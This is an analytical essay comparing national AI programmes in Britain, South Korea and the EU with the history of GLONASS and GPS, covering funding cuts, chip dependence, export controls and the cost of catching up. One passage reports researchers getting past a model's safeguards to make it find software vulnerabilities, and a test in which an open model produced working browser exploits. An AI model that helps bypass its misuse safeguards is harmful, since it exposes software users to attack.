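Even the firm promise of £750 million for Edinburgh covers more than computers. UKRI, the funder, estimated in a notice to suppliers that the hardware would cost £300–330 million including tax, less than half of the total (UKRI (2025)). The rest presumably pays for the building, electricity and staff. The final hardware figure may differ, because in July 2026 UKRI exempted the purchase from the ordinary tender rules on national security grounds and told suppliers to disregard the earlier notice (UKRI (2026)).

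Sovereign AI is the part of the programme most like an investment fund. The government buys shares in young companies and gives them supercomputer time and quick visas. Its first investment was in Callosum, which writes software to make different kinds of chip work together. In November it backed the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). The Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* gives the usual investment as £1 million to £10 million, which can help a start-up but would not pay for a frontier model. In September 2026 technology executives asked for £20 billion in an open letter, forty times the size of the fund (Woollacott's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (2026)).

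Britain owns the sites, runs the machines and has plenty of skilled people, but it buys the main chips from abroad. Isambard-AI uses chips from Nvidia, and Zenith, a £36 million upgrade of a machine in Cambridge, uses chips from AMD, another American company. Fractile and its rivals might change that for running models, though probably not soon for training them.

So far Britain has only delayed its AI plans. The government cancelled planned computers and left Isambard-AI alone, whereas Russia let a working system run down. Britain did, however, make, withdraw and then renew its promises. The next test will come when Isambard-AI needs replacing, as fast AI chips do after a few years.

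### Lumen Sovereign and the £500 million

Britain's best-known attempt at a national model is Lumen Sovereign, from the London start-up Cosine. The £500 million often mentioned alongside it is the size of the whole Sovereign AI programme, according to the UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Cosine was one of six companies that received supercomputer time in April 2026, but only Callosum got an equity investment that day.

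Cosine's share is small. The company's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) gives a budget of 500,000 processor-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in under four days if it ran nothing else. At a plausible rental price of about £2 per processor-hour, that time is worth about £1 million, or one five-hundredth of the £500 million reported in headlines.

That budget also limits what the model can be. DeepSeek used about 2.7 million processor-hours for the main training of V3, on chips of similar power. Cosine plans a model with a trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion are in use at a time, against 37 billion for V3. If Cosine's engineers were as efficient as DeepSeek's and spent every hour on basic training, they could process

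14.8 × (0.5 ÷ 2.7) × (37 ÷ 49.2) ≈ 2 trillion tokens

compared with 14.8 trillion for V3 and about 20 trillion for Russia's GigaChat 4. Nobody could train a competitive general model of that size from nothing on so little.

Cosine does not seem to be planning to build Lumen Sovereign from scratch, although The Next Web's *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026) reports that it will. According to its own technical description, the company intends to take a "known-good" mixture-of-experts design, "upcycle" it to a larger size and continue its training. Upcycling normally means copying the trained parameters of a smaller model into a bigger one, so that the new model starts with what the old one learned.

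Cosine does not name the model that Lumen Sovereign starts from. It adapted its existing coding model, Lumen Outpost, from Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Cosine's *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026). Kimi K2.6 already has a trillion parameters, so Lumen Sovereign probably starts from a smaller model, which may or may not be Chinese.

An adapted model could still be very useful. BAE Systems, HSBC, BT and others have signed memoranda of understanding to help design it, because they want a model that runs on their own premises with no outside connection. A foreign supplier could not switch off such a model, wherever its parameters came from. But the memoranda do not oblige anyone to buy it, and Cosine's claim of "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure" does not account for Isambard-AI's American chips.

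Cosine first aimed to deliver the model in late 2026, and the delay since then is short for an ambitious project. In early December, Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* still called it "planned", with early access for partners before the end of the year and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027.

### South Korea's one-year cut

South Korea's funding swing was broader than Britain's. In June 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol attacked what he saw as a cosy system of sharing out research grants and ordered ministries to review the grants from scratch. Parliament then approved 26.5 trillion won for research and development in 2024, down from 31.1 trillion, the first cut in more than thirty years. About 1.8 trillion of the fall came from moving items to other parts of the budget, so the actual cut was around 10 per cent.

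Universities and institutes had to shrink existing projects, and students and young researchers paid from grants were among the first to suffer. In February 2024, security guards carried a graduate out of a ceremony at KAIST, the country's leading science university, for shouting at Yoon to restore the money.

Yoon's government restored the research budget, with 29.6 trillion won for 2025, and his successor, Lee Jae-myung, raised it to about 35 trillion for 2026. South Korea had lost a year of funding growth even though it was not in a crisis like Russia's and spends a larger share of its income on research than almost any other country. The cut is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because Yoon's government said it was protecting AI and other strategic technologies, and the damage to AI came mostly through the general supply of researchers.

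### A contest to build a national model

Lee made AI a central promise. His government planned to spend about 10 trillion won on it in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Part of the programme is a contest to build a Korean foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants: the internet company Naver, the telecoms company SK Telecom, LG's AI research institute, the AI arm of the games company NC, and the start-up Upstage. The ministry set a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two were left in 2027.

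The state's contribution is reportedly around 530 billion won ($380 million), covering chips, data and researchers' salaries. Three of the teams began with about 500 Nvidia processors each, which the state rented from SK Telecom and Naver. Those two companies used their own processors. This arrangement limits the government's possible losses because it owns few of the chips and stops supporting teams that fall behind. It also gives the companies a reason to spend their own money. An eliminated team keeps its model and staff, so what the state paid for is not lost.

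The ministry judged the first round in January 2026, giving 40 points for standard tests, 35 for an expert review and 25 for user trials. LG came first. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, NC AI for its low score and Naver for breaking the rule on independence. In February it added a start-up, Motif Technologies, bringing the total to four.

### What counts as built from scratch

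The rule that Naver failed to meet was stricter than most definitions of sovereign AI. A team could copy a published design, but it had to start its parameters from fresh values and train them itself. Naver had trained its own language model but took its vision encoder, including the trained parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen. The encoder turns images into numbers the language model can use. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard part and that the core of the system was its own.

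Upstage survived a more serious accusation. On New Year's Day the head of a rival company, Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its 100-billion-parameter model from one by China's Zhipu AI, because some parameters in the two models were almost perfectly similar. But the comparison used "layer normalisation" parameters, which adjust the scale of numbers as they pass through the model. These usually start at one and stay fairly close to it, so unrelated models look alike by this measure. Upstage showed its training records in public the next day, and its accuser apologised.

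Both disputes depended on evidence that outsiders could examine, which makes the Korean rule more useful than a company's claim to be sovereign. Lumen Sovereign, as Cosine describes it, would probably fail the rule. But the rule covers only where a model came from. A Korean company that had downloaded Qwen's encoder could keep using it even if Alibaba published nothing more, so Naver's breach put it at little risk of being cut off. Every team also relied on Nvidia processors, which was a much larger dependence.

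The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI processors, including Nvidia's, need. But the country still buys the processors themselves. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 of them to the Korean government and four industrial groups.

South Korea's research funding had one bad year and then recovered quickly. The model contest started after the recovery, as part of President Lee's programme. His term ends in 2030, and his successor is unlikely to keep every part of the programme.

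### Europe's seven gigafactories

The European Union's largest AI plan has not been cancelled, partly because most of the money has yet to be spent. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. By November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Each would cost a little over €4 billion, compared with €4–5 billion in the earlier versions.

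Only a minority of the €30 billion would be public money. Under rules the Commission proposed in July 2025, the EU would pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries would have to contribute at least as much. If both paid 17 per cent of the whole €30 billion, they would provide about €10 billion, and private investors would have to find the other €20 billion. Galileo's first financial plan, which collapsed, also relied on companies for two-thirds of the money.

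The gigafactories have better commercial prospects than Galileo had, because companies already pay for AI compute, whereas Galileo had to compete with GPS, which was free. Investors had also submitted 76 proposals for sites in 16 countries by June 2025, though none were binding. But customers can also rent compute from Amazon or Microsoft. If the European centres cost more, they will need either governments as customers or laws that steer business towards them, both of which Galileo's planners counted on.

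Europe has a firmer record with publicly funded supercomputers. Parsons estimated in 2025 that EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and its members buy them, would have invested €10 billion by 2027. One result is Jupiter in Germany, an exascale machine that opened in 2025, the year Edinburgh's was originally due. Parsons also listed 13 "AI factories", smaller centres that give companies and researchers access to such machines. The €10 billion covers scientific computing as well as AI, and adding it to the gigafactory total would overstate the amount of new money.

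The sites and operators would be European, but most of the chips would be foreign. Jupiter runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors. At $30,000 each, the 100,000 chips in a gigafactory would cost $3 billion, more than half of its budget. Europe has Mistral's models and ASML's chipmaking machines, which Nvidia's suppliers need. A European processor designed for Jupiter has been delayed for years, and its designers also depend on a factory in Taiwan.

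The Commission had hoped to invite formal bids for the gigafactories by the end of 2025 and missed that date, but the plan has not been through a lapse and restoration like GLONASS's. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, which makes a sudden cancellation like Britain's less likely. The current budget ends in 2027, when few if any of the gigafactories will have been running for long. Their owners will have to replace the chips well before the next budget ends in 2034.

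## Whether the leading country can cut others off

British, Korean and European AI runs largely on American chips, so those governments have to consider whether the United States might withhold them. A similar fear lies behind most alternatives to GPS. The United States degraded civilian GPS for the whole world until 2000 and can jam it in a war zone, but there is no good evidence that it ever cut off a particular country. In AI, the American government and American companies have cut off foreign users several times since 2022.

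### Selective Availability

Until May 2000 the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, a practice it called Selective Availability. The satellites transmitted slightly wrong times, and an error of a tenth of a microsecond puts a measured distance out by 30 metres. The error kept changing, so civilians could not simply subtract it, but military receivers had the codes to remove it.

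The US government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* gives civilian accuracy as 100 metres with the added error and a predicted 20 metres without it. An error of 100 metres hardly matters to a ship in open water, but it is far too large for landing an aircraft in fog or hitting a particular building.

The military could not limit the error to one region, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website. Each satellite broadcasts to about a third of the Earth, so American pilots and surveyors got the same poor signal as a hostile army. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 the military turned the error off, because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops carried civilian ones.

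Users also found a way round it, called differential GPS. A receiver at a precisely known position can compare its measured distances to the satellites with the true ones, work out each satellite's error and radio corrections to nearby receivers. In the 1990s the US Department of Transportation started to build a nationwide version for aircraft. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, points out that one federal agency was then paying to undo the work of another.

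In March 1996 President Bill Clinton's administration decided to end Selective Availability, the error deliberately added to civilian GPS signals, within ten years. The delay gave the military time to find a way of denying GPS only to enemies. It needed only four years, and the added error stopped on 2 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton promised civilians that GPS would be up to ten times more accurate.

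### Jamming, which also works on a second system

The military's replacement was jamming. A satellite's signal is extremely weak after travelling 20,000 km, so a transmitter on the same frequency can easily drown it out, though only in the area around the transmitter. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) announced that the United States could now deny GPS region by region. American forces can keep navigating in a jammed area by using M-code, a newer military signal separate from the civilian ones.

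Having a second system gives little protection against jamming. The operators of GPS, Galileo and BeiDou put their main civilian signals in the same or similar frequency bands so that a cheap receiver could use them all. Weeden notes that this also makes them easier to jam at the same time. GLONASS traditionally uses different frequencies, but a jammer can cover those as well.

Encrypted military signals are harder to imitate, but an enemy can still jam them. In March 2026 Al Jazeera quoted an analyst who called BeiDou's military signal "essentially unjammable". Todd Humphreys, a navigation engineer at the University of Texas, replied that BeiDou's designers were "subject to the same physics" as everyone else (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"*, 2026). He told the Resilient Navigation and Timing (RNT) Foundation, an American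 group, that the United States could do much to interfere with BeiDou (RNT Foundation, *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera*, 2026).

A country's own satellites therefore protect it if a foreign operator degrades or switches off the signal at its source. They also give its armed forces their own encrypted signal. But any country with a transmitter can interfere with reception. Weeden cites a 2024 study by OpsGroup, an organisation of people who work in international aviation, which found interference affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. American export rules make the problem worse by restricting sales of receivers that can resist jamming.

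### China's lost missiles, 1996

The best-known story of GPS denial comes from the Taiwan Strait crisis of March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. A retired senior Chinese military official told the South China Morning Post that the first of three missiles hit its target but "we lost track of the second and the third". The official called this an unforgettable humiliation and said it led China to build its own satellite navigation system (Chan, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*). According to the RNT Foundation's *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*, China blamed the United States for altering or blocking the GPS signals that guided the missiles.

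This is weak evidence because it relies on one person's memory, years after the event, and the published account gets some of the background wrong. China fired four missiles that month, three on 8 March and one on 13 March. The article links the crisis to Taiwanese president Lee Teng-hui's proposal for "state-to-state" relations, which he did not make until 1999. A failed radar or radio link on the ground could also explain losing track of a missile.

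The United States probably could not have cut off GPS around Taiwan in March 1996 from the satellites. Selective Availability, which made the civilian signal less accurate, was already on worldwide, and the military could not increase the error over Taiwan alone. Switching satellites off would have affected users across much of the world. The US government's *Frequently Asked Questions* on GPS states that the government has never deactivated the system since declaring it operational in 1995, and that millions of users who monitor the signal would have noticed. The government has an interest in saying so, but recordings of the signal from March 1996 would show if the claim were false.

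Local jamming is harder to rule out, because the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. However, it did not set up its programme for denying GPS regionally until that same month. It had older radio jammers, but nobody has produced evidence that it used one on the missiles.

The 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis also cannot be the reason China started BeiDou, because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2017) dates Chinese spending on the system from 1994. At most, the lost missiles made it easier for the programme's supporters to get more money.

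### India's refused request, 1999

In the 1999 Kargil war, Indian forces fought to drive Pakistani troops off mountain positions in Kashmir. According to ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years*, the United States denied India the GPS access that would have revealed where those troops were. Another ThePrint article describes a refused request for GPS data on enemy locations.

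GPS could not have located Pakistani soldiers, because its satellites only broadcast signals and cannot detect receivers or troops on the ground. If India did ask for help in finding Pakistani positions, it probably wanted satellite photographs. It may also have asked for access to the accurate military signal. The United States could have refused either request without changing the civilian signal, which India seems to have kept using. *GPS FIXED IN FIGHTER AIRCRAFT FOR 1ST TIME IN KARGIL WAR*, Chauhan's interview with a retired Indian air commander, reports that the air force fitted GPS to its fighters during the war.

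Lele (2016), an analyst at an Indian defence institute, found no official public information that the United States had denied India GPS, only a few references in the media. Lele dates the start of work on NavIC, India's own navigation system, to around 2010. Other accounts say the government approved it in 2006, which was still seven years after the 1999 Kargil war. The United States may plausibly have refused India something, but it probably did not cut India off from GPS.

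Such stories, true or not, were easy to believe while the United States could still turn Selective Availability back on. In 2007 James Miller, a GPS specialist at NASA, told an official advisory board that many countries still distrusted GPS because they thought the United States could turn it off at any time (Government Executive, *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals*, 2007). That September the US government announced that it would buy the GPS III satellites without Selective Availability.

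### Four ways to withhold AI

The evidence of denial is much better for AI, because the companies and governments responsible have usually announced it themselves.

Export controls on chips are the slowest way to cut a country off. The American controls on sales to China, which began in October 2022, have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them. Chips that a customer already has keep working, so the controls mainly limit expansion and replacement, much as sanctions on electronics did for GLONASS satellites.

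AI companies can also refuse to serve a country. OpenAI never officially offered its models in China, but many Chinese developers used them anyway through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. In June 2024 OpenAI told these developers that it would block them from 9 July. Chinese competitors quickly offered free use to anyone who switched. The block was incomplete because Microsoft still sold OpenAI's models to some business customers in China through its own cloud.

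Anthropic went further in September 2025 by barring customers based on who owned them. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had kept using its models through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, and that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state. The rule applies to any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions that Anthropic does not serve, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A majority Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore can therefore lose access because of its ownership, whatever its own conduct.

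An organisation under sanctions can lose its cloud services, and any AI that runs on them. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union put the company under sanctions. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara. Neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had imposed the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month.

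The remaining method is to give the strongest models only to selected customers. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In November Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

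The pause in general release is for safety and affects American customers too. But a foreign government that wants the best model for its cyberdefence now needs a company in San Francisco to choose it as a partner, even if that government has no dispute with the United States.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The clearest case of access to AI being cut off affected allies and rivals alike. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of those safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

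On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

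Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Selective Availability had the same flaw, because the government could not target the foreigners it was worried about without also affecting its own citizens. Anthropic's cut-off was limited, though, because customers could still use its older models.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic said several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

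The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had approved access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while the company was still negotiating over its international partners.

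### Signals, accounts and copies

A single user is much easier to cut off from AI than from GPS. A GPS receiver has no account and transmits nothing, so the operator doesn't know it exists and cannot refuse it service without affecting everyone else nearby.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. Each request comes from an account, which usually has a payment method and a rough location attached. The provider can close one account or block a whole country within minutes, but it may not know who is behind an account. Subsidiaries and resellers can hide a customer's ownership, and Anthropic's trouble in June shows that a provider may know little about its customers' nationality.

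Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot remotely delete the copy, though it can stop publishing new versions or change the licence for future ones. The user still needs chips to run the model, and the copy will fall behind newer models.

| | What the supplier knows about the user | What a cut-off stops |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian GPS signal | Nothing | Service for everybody in the jammed area |
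| AI chips | Usually the first buyer | New supplies |
| Hosted model | Account, payment and approximate location | All use, almost at once |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Little or nothing | Future versions |

A government worried about losing access to foreign AI models can get a good deal of protection by keeping a downloaded model on computers in its own country. This costs far less than a navigation system, but it does not secure the supply of chips or access to the strongest closed models.

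### What a cut-off costs the leader

One argument against paying for a second system is that the leading country would be foolish to cut off its friends, since it would lose customers and push them into building rival systems. The history of GPS gives this some support. Weeden writes that the United States blocked both European participation in GPS and an international alternative. Europe then decided to build Galileo, and American attempts to dissuade it only made it more determined.

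The United States drew some of the right conclusions. It repeatedly rejected proposals to charge for GPS, partly because fees would have encouraged other countries to compete. When it ended Selective Availability, the White House expected the market for GPS applications to grow from $8 billion to more than $16 billion within three years. In 2004 the United States agreed with the EU to make the civilian signals of GPS and Galileo compatible and to keep an open service free. Trade was only part of the reason for these decisions, because the military had also found a better way to deny GPS to enemies, but the United States did give up some of its power over foreign users.

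Cutting off an AI customer costs the supplier more directly than cutting off a GPS user, because AI companies charge for their services and GPS is free. Anthropic still barred China-controlled firms, a rule that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). But the rule was aimed at a US rival, so it does not show how much revenue a company would give up to cut off customers in Britain or Japan.

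The June order is a better test, and it weakens the argument. Four months earlier, the White House was telling foreign governments they could build sovereign AI on American technology. It then barred their citizens from the best public model without warning. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, but the company and the government both attributed its end to the new safeguards, and neither mentioned lost trade. Fear of losing customers may shorten such cut-offs, but it evidently did not prevent this one.

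There is some evidence that customers respond to cutoffs by switching suppliers. Free Malaysia Today reports that the lack of OpenAI's products in China spurred the growth of Chinese models, though China's own ban on ChatGPT must have helped too. The International Criminal Court's experience is more relevant to America's allies. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but by that October the court was reportedly planning to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product.

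Customers for AI models also have alternatives. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. For most purposes, a company that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one that is less than a year behind. That makes the threat of a cut-off less frightening, and the United States could lose the customer permanently if it carried out the threat.

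## How far the GLONASS pattern carries over to AI

A government that no longer trusts American suppliers has to consider whether it could keep an AI programme of its own going for decades. The history of GLONASS suggests an answer, which rests on four premises:

1. A national system decays unless its owner keeps renewing it.
2. State budgets swing, so sooner or later a government will stop paying for renewal.
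3. A later government can restore the system if it is willing to pay.
4. The restored system makes the country independent of foreign suppliers.

If all four conditions hold, a lapse in a national AI programme would be expensive but reversible. A government could start a programme without worrying much that a successor might let it lapse, because any later government could restore it.

Nobody seems to have made this argument in print. Writers on sovereign AI usually choose other comparisons. Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls data centres "AI factories", which groups them with power plants and shipyards. *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* (Benaich, 2025) uses the example of Qwant, a French search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. Histories of GLONASS do not discuss AI. The four premises, and any estimate of how much a GLONASS-style pause would harm an AI programme, are therefore inferences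 from separate evidence on GLONASS and on AI.

### What wears out

Russia and India both lost service after they stopped launching, which makes the need for renewal of satellites easy to show. But an AI programme has no single part like a satellite, and its chips, models and workforce decline in different ways.

Chips are the part of AI that comes closest to the GLONASS pattern. In 2025 the big American cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. Amazon had just cut its figure for some servers from six years to five because AI was changing so fast. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years would be more realistic for AI chips. These are estimates of how long a chip is worth using, and many chips will still work after that, just as many GLONASS satellites have outlived their guarantee.

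Working chips are worth replacing because new ones are much better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the same money buys about seven times as much performance after five years, and the old chips take up electricity and space that new ones would use better.

A finance ministry would still be tempted to save money by putting off replacement, as Russia did in 1996. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre as $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If half of the $38 billion goes on servers that last five years, replacing them costs nearly $4 billion a year, about four times as much as running the site. A government that stopped replacing them would save most of the yearly bill, and few users would notice for the first year or two.

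An AI programme would decline more gently than GLONASS did, though. With 12 of its 24 satellites, GLONASS was unavailable about half the time, and Russia could not arrange for the remaining satellites to be overhead when its generals needed them. A data centre with half its chips can run the same model for half as many people, and the government can choose who gets access.

A trained model does not wear out. Its parameters are numbers in a file, and a copy saved in 2026 will work just as well in 2036 if somebody still has a computer that can run it. But it falls behind quickly. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The lead on the index changed at least six times between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about once every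 six weeks. Some of those leads were smaller than the margin of error, so a model that has just lost first place may be hardly any worse than the new leader, but the difference is plain after a year or two.

How much this matters depends on the job. A model that writes up doctors' notes well enough today will do it equally well in five years, though it will lack information about new drugs. But a model that looks for flaws in a government's software has to keep up with the attackers' models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. A defender with a five-year-old model would face attackers with models at least that capable.

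Navigation involves less of this competition. A position accurate to five metres is as useful to a ship's captain today as it was in 2011, however accurate Galileo has become.

Nobody seems to have measured how fast a programme loses skilled people once its funding stops, but other employers are eager to hire them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The American salaries are still about twice as high after allowing for lower prices in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

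A lapsed AI programme would probably find it harder to keep its staff than GLONASS did. The company that designed GLONASS's satellites also made communications satellites, which gave its engineers other work during the lapse. AI researchers have many more places to go. The government can hire back those who join a private company in the same country, or buy what they make, but it has probably lost those who move to California.

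### Public budgets and private money

Public funding has swung in Russia, Britain and South Korea, but American funding for GPS and Chinese funding for BeiDou apparently never ran out. A national programme therefore risks losing its funding but is not certain to, and an AI programme faces that risk only to the extent that it depends on public money.

Most AI does not depend on state funding as GLONASS did. When the Russian state stopped paying for GLONASS, nobody else launched a satellite. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Anthropic alone spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that pace it spends as much in two weeks as Britain has promised for its entire AI Hardware Plan. If the British government cancelled the plan, researchers and start-ups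 would lose cheap computing time, but British companies would go on using and selling AI.

Private funding can also fall. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations. Chinese companies have less income, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors pulled back, programmes that expect companies to pay most of the cost, such as the EU's gigafactories, would lose funding first. But the leading companies would slow down as well, so a country would fall less far behind than if only its own government had stopped paying.

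AI also differs from satellite navigation in that each extra user costs money. A satellite transmits the same signal however many receivers pick it up, but every answer from a model takes computing time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

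If a country of 50 million people had given everyone ten such answers a day, or about 180 billion a year, the bill would have been $55 billion at the first price and about $73 million at the second. These figures are not forecasts, because everyday questions are easier than those in the test, AI agents that work for hours use far more computing than a single answer does, and companies may be selling below cost. Unlike GLONASS, a successful national AI service would still need a budget that could grow with demand.

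### Catching up with a moving target

Russia restored GLONASS by returning to 24 satellites, the number it had in 1996. The government also wanted to match the accuracy of GPS, which had improved in the meantime, but its main target had stayed the same for 15 years. A government that wants frontier AI, however, has to match systems that are constantly improving.

Imagine a country whose largest training run uses as much compute as any in the world. Its government then stops training models for T years. If the compute used for frontier models grows g-fold a year, the largest run elsewhere will by then exceed the country's last one by a factor of

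gap = gᵀ

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a five-year pause leaves a gap of 4⁵, or 1,024 times. In its latest figures, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six. At fivefold growth, the gap is 3,125 times.

Growth in the computing power used for frontier training could slow. Part of the increase has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them further would no longer be worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would drop to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. In the long run, frontier training cannot grow faster than the supply of chips, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing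 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in frontier training compute | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (same as chip sales) | 2.5 | 6 | 98 |
| 3.6-fold (runs stop getting longer) | 3.6 | 13 | About 600 |
| 4-fold (low end of measured range) | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 5-fold (measured since 2020) | 5 | 25 | 3,125 |
| 6-fold (high end of measured range) | 6 | 36 | 7,776 |

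The cost of matching the frontier rises more slowly than the compute required, because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if matching the frontier cost $100 million before the pause, it would cost about $53 billion five years later. Restoring GLONASS, by contrast, cost perhaps twice what planners expected in 2001, after inflation.

Construction adds to the delay, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If the computing power used at the frontier grows fivefold a year, it will grow about 25-fold in that time. A government restarting its programme would have to plan the data centre for the frontier two years ahead, without knowing how much computing power that will require.

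The gap in ability would be smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower on the index. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

A latecomer can also copy existing systems. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, saves further compute. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used distillation among other methods and beat comparable models with a sixth of the training data.

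Epoch AI concludes that all this probably could not make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Leading companies can copy published ideas too, and they can withhold their strongest models from anyone who wants to distil them. Even with a tenfold saving in compute, a country that had paused for five years would be short by a factor of more than 300.

Very few countries would start from the frontier of AI. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 280 times that of Britain's Isambard-AI. A five-year pause would widen a gap that Britain already cannot close with anything like its present budget.

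### The old level for less

A government that wanted only the model it would have had before the pause could build it for much less money. Each year, better methods and data reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold reduction per year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold reduction per year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

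The higher figures are hard to believe over long periods. A tenfold reduction every year would make DeepSeek V3 about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and Epoch AI doubts that improved algorithms could explain a gain that large. Some of the gains also appear only in very large training runs, so a country that trains small models may not get them in full.

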